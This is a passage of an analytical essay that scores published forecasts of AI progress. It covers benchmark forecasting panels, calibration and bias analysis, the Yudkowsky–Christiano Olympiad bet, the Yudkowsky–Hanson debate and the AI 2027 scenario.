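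The published trend lines do little to show which forecasters to trust. Anyone could extend METR's seven-month trend. Choosing the faster rate took more judgement, but METR offered it as a possibility without giving a probability, so it can't be scored. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, made a riskier forecast. It estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Few people who extend trends predict a change in the trend and give a reason for it. Testing this forecast on METR's own measure will require longer tasks.

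## Panels of forecasters whose questions have resolved

A forecaster may know things that a trend line leaves out, such as which skills companies are working on. Since 2021 several organisations have asked groups of people for numerical forecasts of ML progress, and enough of the questions have resolved to check the answers. These panels are the closest anyone has come to Bensinger's imagined test of 50 tasks, though each covered only a handful of benchmarks.

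### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley, used the forecasting platform Hypermind to collect predictions about four benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems that need a free-form answer, and MMLU is the set of multiple-choice exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still recognise images that have been altered to mislead it, and Something Something v2 tests whether it can recognise actions in videos. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes.

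| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell far into the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and a forecast of no change would have missed the result by 43.4 points. The forecasters' central estimate for MATH was only slightly better than that.

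One system, Google's Minerva, caused the miss on MATH. The benchmark's creators, including Steinhardt, had written in 2021 that making models larger would be an impractical way to reach high scores if the trend they saw continued, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Google did use a very large model, but it also trained the model further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took a majority vote among many answers. Scores did rise slowly with model size, but nobody could work out from that trend how much the other steps would add.

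Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. The size and direction of the contest's largest error therefore depended on when one company published its result.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply done a bad job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made some of them look overconfident. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own predictions, was even further off on MATH, and he later gave a 90% chance that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Its members could enter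 any distribution, and Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast four years before that date. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the Hypermind panel expected a score as high as 52% by 2025, and he doubted that his own range would have reached 50%.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his forecast was slightly too high, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, so that forecast was somewhat too low. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better.

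The Hypermind forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote up his own, and he argued then that this was too low because a system combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would already reach 74.2%. They did better than Steinhardt on MATH, where their range was narrower than his and still contained the result. Their longer-range forecasts for MMLU were worse. In 2021 they predicted 63.4% for June 2023, which Chinchilla passed a year early and which was 23 points too low.

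Steinhardt also graded the reasoning he had published in advance. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and thought it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. By his count, the gain was 18 points. He had correctly named several of the causes, including a larger model and better use of written reasoning, but forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. He had also overlooked that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respect, as this one was because it had much less training on mathematics.

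The result also depended on the rules. The paper that set the MATH record described a better way of choosing among many answers, which raised the score by about 10 more points. That higher score didn't count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. Readers of Steinhardt's post then disagreed about whether a test of problem-solving should allow calculators.

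The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. This fits most of the results for MATH and MMLU, but it doesn't fit adversarial CIFAR-10 or Steinhardt's second forecast for MATH. In 2022 Steinhardt thought ML experts were worse than general forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, and he suspects that people do better when they write down a number and have some incentive to get it right.

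### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second panel was larger. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

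By the middle of 2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks. One of these, QuALITY, tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
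| The MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| The QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts on every benchmark. If these were four independent yes-or-no events, the experts would lead by 6 bits under the logarithmic rule, or odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour. But better language models contributed to all four results, so they were not independent. If we count them as a single event, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on which row we use.

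In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%. They raised their forecasts in the later stage. Steinhardt points out that the experts may have done better at first simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32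 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their accuracy on AI could reflect knowledge of the field, but the result would have been the same if specialists simply tend to be optimistic about their own subject.

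The participants outscored a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual participants did not outscore a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend.

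These comparisons cover every subject in the tournament, and many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is very hard to beat on such questions, but it was a poor forecast for the AI benchmarks. When the record on MATH was about 50%, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80%, which was too low but closer than "no change". A trend for MATH is hard to define because the record had just gone from 7% to 50% in one step.

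### The AI Digest surveys

In a third panel, AI Digest (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, mostly about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The organisers recruited through social media, their newsletter and personal contacts, so the respondents were self-selected. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030, a more dramatic view than most experts hold.

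The survey covered five benchmarks: RE-Bench (research engineering), SWE-bench Verified (software repair), Cybench (cybersecurity), OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). The last column compares the panel's median forecast with a forecast of no change from the scores respondents were first given. A perfect forecast would get 100%, and one no better than the no-change forecast would get 0%.

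| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the "no change" error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 73% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

On the same measure, Steinhardt's panel had removed 13% of the error for MATH. The 2025 results are much better, and are the best evidence from any panel that people can predict benchmark scores a year ahead.

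Some of the accuracy was luck, however. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was nearly exact because it combined these opposite errors.

Individual rankings are also hard to compare because some people forecast before o3 was announced and others afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but eighth among the 138 who forecast before the announcement. Two of his colleagues who forecast afterwards came 10th and 16th.

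Some of the starting and final scores also had problems. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The final RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. The makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and year-end scores aren't strictly comparable.

Epoch AI also read the explanations some respondents gave. On Cybench, where the panel's forecast was furthest off, some didn't extend existing trends and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, the panel's forecast was too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies were working hard on this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were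 broadly right and is unsure why the score didn't come closer to 90%.

Forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied a 3.4-fold increase, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. On a logarithmic scale, about half the error came from the outdated figure and the rest from underestimating growth, since revenue actually increased 4.8-fold.

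Respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Excessive caution about AI's effects on the world therefore does not explain both errors.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives the medians an average Brier score of 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time.

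That verdict depends on how the organisers resolved the disputed weapons question. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest said at the time that the question could no longer be resolved. Without it, the average score improves to 0.28, and the panel's forecasts look good rather than bad.

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI helps people in their work. It closed on 25 January, but the questions run to the end of the year, so we can't yet tell whether forecasters can predict benchmark scores as well as they did in 2025.

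### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. It includes more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to run the panel until 2028, which should produce the multi-year record that the other panels lack.

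The median expert surveyed in late 2025 predicted that the best score on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher and that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

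One reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, and a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast of 14% was still too low, but the score of 33% doesn't show precisely by how much.

In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes with 80% success instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview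 at 3.1 hours. The public's forecast was already too low, and the other two were only slightly higher than the new record, with more than seven months left in the year.

The experts and superforecasters may have been using an outdated trend. If the record doubles every seven months, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what both groups predicted. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 6.4 hours. METR had published evidence of the faster rate well before the survey.

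LEAP has also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median dates were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. If so, even the earliest median date was probably too late.

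Good Judgment, the company that works with the superforecasters, disputes that AI systems have caught up with them. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions with one another and revise their answers often. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection is fair. AI systems may have matched the recorded scores without being as good as a team of superforecasters working today.

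Early comparisons of this kind are also biased toward finding underestimates. Many LEAP questions ask for the highest score by some date, and a record can only rise. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months before the deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. Anyone who checks the 2026 forecasts on these questions before the end of the year will therefore find underestimates and no overestimates, even if the panel made equal numbers of both.

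A few LEAP questions are also easy to misread. The institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. It had asked them what percentage of panelists would choose that description of events in 2030, and it corrected the report after readers pointed out the difference. A panelist who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to disagree.

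### How wide the forecasts should be

A panel's median can be accurate even when its members are badly overconfident. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers of his website to test themselves for overconfidence with 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. For many of them, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest.

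The ranges were so narrow that at least half of them will miss the answer to this question, whatever it turns out to be. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could therefore conclude without waiting for 2027 that readers were overconfident. Readers could have entered 0% to 100% to be certain of including the answer. He found the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

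The AI Digest respondents did much better. About a third of them gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges did, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark total is close to the ideal 80%, but it rests on only five results, each of which determined whether hundreds of people were right or wrong.

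A longer horizon may explain part of the difference, since Carlini's readers were forecasting two to five years ahead and the AI Digest panel only one. People with little forecasting practice also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Steinhardt and the experts in the 2022 tournament had almost the same median for MATH in 2024 (80.7% and 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave the result a 7% chance of exceeding 97.5% and a 15% chance of exceeding 95%.

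### Bias and scatter

How we should choose between forecasters depends partly on why they made such large errors on AI. If progress is erratic, they will miss in both directions and nobody can do much better. But if they share a bias, such as expecting progress to be slower than it is, somebody who notices it can correct for it and build a better record.

A standard formula separates the two:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

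The first term on the right measures bias, and the second measures scatter, or how much the errors differ from one another. The next table applies the formula to two sets of one-year forecasts, leaving out RE-Bench because its scores aren't percentages. A positive error means the result was higher than the forecast.

| Panel | Errors, in points | Average error | Share of squared error due to bias |
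|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, June 2022 | +37.6, +10.4, −3.8, +2.3 | +11.6 | 35% |
| AI Digest, end of 2025 | −7.1, +20.0, +12.6, +0.7 | +6.6 | 28% |

Both averages are positive, but four errors rarely cancel exactly, so the first term would make up 25% of the total on average even if the forecasters had no bias and their errors were independent. The observed shares are barely higher than that, so the one-year forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Most of the error in Steinhardt's contest came from one system published on one particular day.

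The longer forecasts look more biased. In 2021, the Hypermind panel expected scores on MATH to pass 50% only by 2025, but they did so three years earlier. In the 2022 tournament, all four AI results were higher than either group expected. The MMLU forecasts also allow a rough test of how the error grew. Independent yearly surprises would partly cancel, making a typical error about 1.4 times larger over two years than over one, whereas underestimating progress by the same amount each year would double it. The Hypermind panel's error was 10.4 points after one year and 23 after two, slightly more than double. This fits a steady underestimate, but it is only one benchmark.

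Counting the misses in the same direction also overstates the evidence, because several have a common cause. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and their happening would be overwhelming evidence that those probabilities were wrong. But if one general advance in language models could produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3% (1 in 43), the probability the superforecasters gave to the Olympiad result alone. They would still look too pessimistic, but unexpectedly rapid progress in one technology might explain all four misses.

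One possible common cause is low forecasts of spending. In the same tournament, superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, and experts by about 6% to 20%. Epoch's estimates ranged from 34% to 91%. Someone who assumes slow growth in spending will expect slow progress on nearly every benchmark, but can correct all of those forecasts by changing one assumption.

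One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that forecasters in 2021 may have expected less investment in machine learning than the field received. If so, each dollar could have produced less progress than they expected, even though total progress was greater. The forecasters would then have underestimated investment and perhaps been too optimistic about the technology, but a record of benchmark scores alone would not reveal that optimism.

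### Whether anyone could have corrected the misses

After the first results, another reader suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores on other benchmarks improved once researchers started working on them. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted this was hindsight. The comparison is a good argument for a wider forecast in 2021, but it doesn't show that anyone could have known the jump would come in the first year.

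Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would not have corrected the errors either. The people who answered the FrontierMath question after the o3 announcement knew earlier forecasts had been far too low, but their own forecasts were too high. The panel as a whole also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI thinks respondents reacted too strongly to the o3 announcement, and says it made the same mistake by expecting FrontierMath scores to pass 50%.

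The best example of someone correcting a forecast before the question resolved is still Steinhardt's MMLU forecast in July 2022. He had seen forecasters underestimate progress the year before, gave a specific reason why the Hypermind median was too low, and published his own distribution. The Metaculus crowd reached a similar forecast on the same day. The Hypermind forecasters had another month and could read his argument, but the result still fell far outside their range. On this question, at least, other people had used public information to avoid the Hypermind forecasters' mistake.

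Steinhardt was less successful the previous year, when he expected the jump on MATH even less than the panel did. He and Metaculus then did well on two benchmarks, but these largely measured the same improvement in language models. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the one on MATH. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament stayed out of the MMLU questions because he already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. The other forecasters had to guess what OpenAI had built.

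## Bets, debates and scenarios by named individuals

Most people whose views on AI get attention have never answered a long list of forecasting questions. They have made a bet or two, or written arguments that somebody later graded, and a few have published detailed scenarios. The value of such a record depends on whether the person stated the claims in advance, how many of them are independent, and whose forecasts we compare them with.

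### The Math Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on one bet, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought this was significantly more than five years away, but settled on 8% after looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals.

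Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published the terms in February 2022. The stake was credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold at any contest from 2022 to 2025, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano stood to gain less because both men expected no gold medal, so its absence would barely have favoured either of them.

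With one extra bit, someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better forecaster would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano originally put this in the terms, but moved it to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong. The reader would have multiplied the odds by about 1.05 rather than 2. Christiano agreed that neither man had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. The bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, but people want to know whose model of AI is right.

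He expected a gold medal to change his views about AI more than his view of Yudkowsky. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds. He did not think the bet tested whether trends can be extended, because theorem-proving had almost no trend to extend.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better bets. Yudkowsky named events that he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano did not expect that before the dangerous period either. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before then unless the world was ending.

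### How the bet came out

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion that reproduces the announcement, gives the score as 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The model worked within the contest's time limits and without tools, and three former medallists graded its proofs for the company. Google announced its result two days later. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that Google's model had the same score and had solved the same five problems. The Olympiad's graders had marked Google's proofs, which removed most of the doubt about whether a model had performed at gold level.

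Before the contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet when he commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market. He would give no partial credit for incomplete proofs and would not let a company make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also pointed out that the deadline was ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had given 8% to an AI built before that summer's contest. The July results made this difference unimportant.

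The market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved "yes", and according to a later comment under the original bet, Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won his one bit.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and neither company's model solved problem 6, the hardest in 2025. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this, so it doesn't help compare the two forecasters. A commenter who had served on the jury of another hard mathematics contest anticipated the 2025 outcome well, arguing in 2022 that an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because existing methods could already handle many of the easier ones.

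Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on the bet, but other people did better than both. The next table shows scores for four forecasts of a gold medal, taken from the discussion of the bet and its prediction market.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | −3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −2.6 bits |
| A commenter who cited only intuition | 30% | −1.7 bits |
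| The market, after one trader had pushed it down from 58% | 40% | −1.3 bits |

The commenter beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Christiano had worried about this when he made the bet. He thought most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%, and wished Yudkowsky had taken the more unusual position. A win would then have set Yudkowsky apart from other informed people as well as from Christiano.

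The contest also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. Commenters on OpenAI's announcement noted that problem 3, usually among the hardest, was exceptionally easy that year. By one commenter's count, the contest hadn't had five problems this easy in twenty years. Yudkowsky's win still counts, because both men knew that the difficulty varied. Christiano had even written that an AI's best chance came from having four attempts, one of which might fall in an easy year.

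Greg Burnham, who analyses AI's mathematical abilities, had made a bolder forecast shortly before the contest. He gave a 70% chance of gold to AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs a computer can check, and said that if it won gold, the likely reason would be an easy set of problems. The problems were easy, but the systems that won gold were language models writing proofs in ordinary English, and he said afterwards that he had not expected them to do this so soon. Anyone who recorded only "gold, 70%" would count the forecast as a clear success and miss his error about language models.

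If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, he could expect to outscore Christiano by only 0.05 bits per bet like this one. They would need about 280 independent bets of the same kind for his expected lead to be twice its standard deviation. Before the results came in, Christiano attributed his error to overestimating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and to Yudkowsky naturally picking the estimate he disagreed with most. Christiano also said that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

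### Foresight remembered afterwards

In the 2022 exchange, Christiano cited two unpublished forecasts as examples of his foresight. He wrote that in 2013 he expected a program to beat the best human Go players within a few years, because he had extended a trend in how well such programs played. He also wrote that he later gave, in discussions inside OpenAI, at least a 25% chance that making language models larger would work as well as it did in GPT-3.

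These memories may be accurate. The Go trend was public, and Christiano says that extending it pointed to expert play in 2017 or 2018, a little after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. But his account is the only evidence readers have of the probabilities he had in mind, and they don't know how many other developments he gave a 25% chance. If there were four, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect one to happen, and would later remember that one rather than the other three.

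Christiano acknowledged most of this. He said the examples shouldn't persuade other people, and that he offered them to explain why he doubted Yudkowsky's claims to superior foresight. Those claims were also undocumented, so the examples are a reasonable reply to them. But they are much weaker evidence of skill than the Olympiad bet, even though Christiano lost it.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

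Yudkowsky's claim to have done better than Robin Hanson is easier to check, because their arguments are in print. The debate began on a blog in 2008, continued in person in 2011 and ended with essays published up to 2013. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI might improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson expected improvement to spread across the economy, with no single system getting so far ahead.

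Neither outcome has happened, but the two men also made many smaller claims. A LessWrong member later went through the roughly 700-page record and graded the claims on which strong evidence had since appeared. Few claims came with probabilities, so the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five of the questions seemed relatively clear.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's choice |
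|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would scanned human brains running on computers come before AI built from algorithms? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Could different AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs became standard | No | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI system carry over to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
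| Would progress depend more on computing power or on better algorithms? | Computing power and stored knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson, depending on which topics mattered most.

Several readers disagreed with individual verdicts. On the third question, the reviewer pointed out that engineers routinely reuse parts of trained models and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their parameters. One reader replied that developers mostly train new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Another said that averaging works only when the models started from the same initial parameters and shared their early training, so it doesn't let most large models exchange knowledge.

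The question about computing power was also open to argument. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and researchers have since relied on enormous increases in computing power. One reader thought that if somebody had sent today's research papers back to 2008 without today's chips, people would have got pretty far pretty quickly. Nobody can test this, but if he is right, algorithms mattered more than the reviewer allowed.

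If only the verdict on sharing knowledge changed, the 3–2 result for Hanson would become a 3–2 result for Yudkowsky. The third and fourth questions concern nearly the same thing, so they are not independent tests. Five coin flips would split 3–2 in one direction or the other about 62% of the time. The record does not support Yudkowsky's claim to have clearly beaten Hanson, and it gives Hanson's supporters little reason to claim the opposite.

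One reader concluded more harshly that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it "might have been astrology the whole time". That seems unfair for Cyc, on which Yudkowsky was plainly right and Hanson had partly backed down by 2011. The remark fits the disputed questions better, because neither man had said what result would prove him wrong.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

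Ben Garfinkel's 2022 critique, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, cites some of Yudkowsky's early predictions, including that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team would be able to build AGI before 2010. Both predictions were wrong. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's current belief in near-certain extinction from AI followed the same pattern.

Garfinkel had described his examples as cherry-picked. In a follow-up comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he said he had used the examples that came to mind immediately. He had first planned to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised that he could not defend this and might find more favourable examples if he looked. He also conceded that he had not shown how to weigh these failures against Yudkowsky's early insights about AI risk.

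Garfinkel still thought the examples revealed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology claim to a foolish school essay that anyone might have written. He replied that few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He acknowledged that critics might be able to compile an equally damaging list for other public intellectuals. That would bring the likelihood ratio closer to one, because two bad misses tell us little about a person if nearly everyone who makes bold claims has two.

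Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that a mixed record was "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. In his view, most people without embarrassing predictions had never made large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still give his ideas a lot of weight. He thought finding the right considerations was rarer and more valuable than assigning them exactly the right probabilities.

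Ngo gave a rough calculation for a funder deciding whether to support work that succeeds only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and other researchers give 10%. The funder halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

Ignoring Yudkowsky would give 0.1, so the estimated value of the work changes by a factor of only about two. Ngo thought this was small compared with the other uncertainties in such a decision.

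Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the probabilities can matter far more than this. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. At that probability, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would help in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would cause a catastrophe in the others anyway. Shah put the chance below 50%, which would make preventing the pandemic at least 5,000 times as valuable. Even if the second-hand figure is wrong, his example shows that calibration matters when a decision depends directly on the probability.

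Ngo's argument gives people a reason to read Yudkowsky but not to adopt his probabilities, because a person can be the first to notice a danger and still be poor at estimating how likely it is. Garfinkel replied that he had been criticising only the adoption of those probabilities.

### Scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues

A written scenario can cover far more than a bet. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI year by year. Admirers often cite it as a reason to take his later work seriously.

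Scenarios are hard to score because they are stories instead of lists of questions, so a grader has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. A generous grader can divide one correct prediction about a product into six successes that all depend on that product. Scenarios also usually lack probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the author thought a detail was 90% likely or just plausible enough to include.

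In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many figures that readers could check over time. In it, AI systems take over all coding work early in 2027 and become superintelligent, or far better than people at essentially everything, by the end of that year.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later revised. It gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 meant that reality was on schedule and 0.5 meant that it was moving half as fast. It then combined the multipliers within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and took the mean or median of the categories. Depending on the choice, the result was between 58% and 66%.

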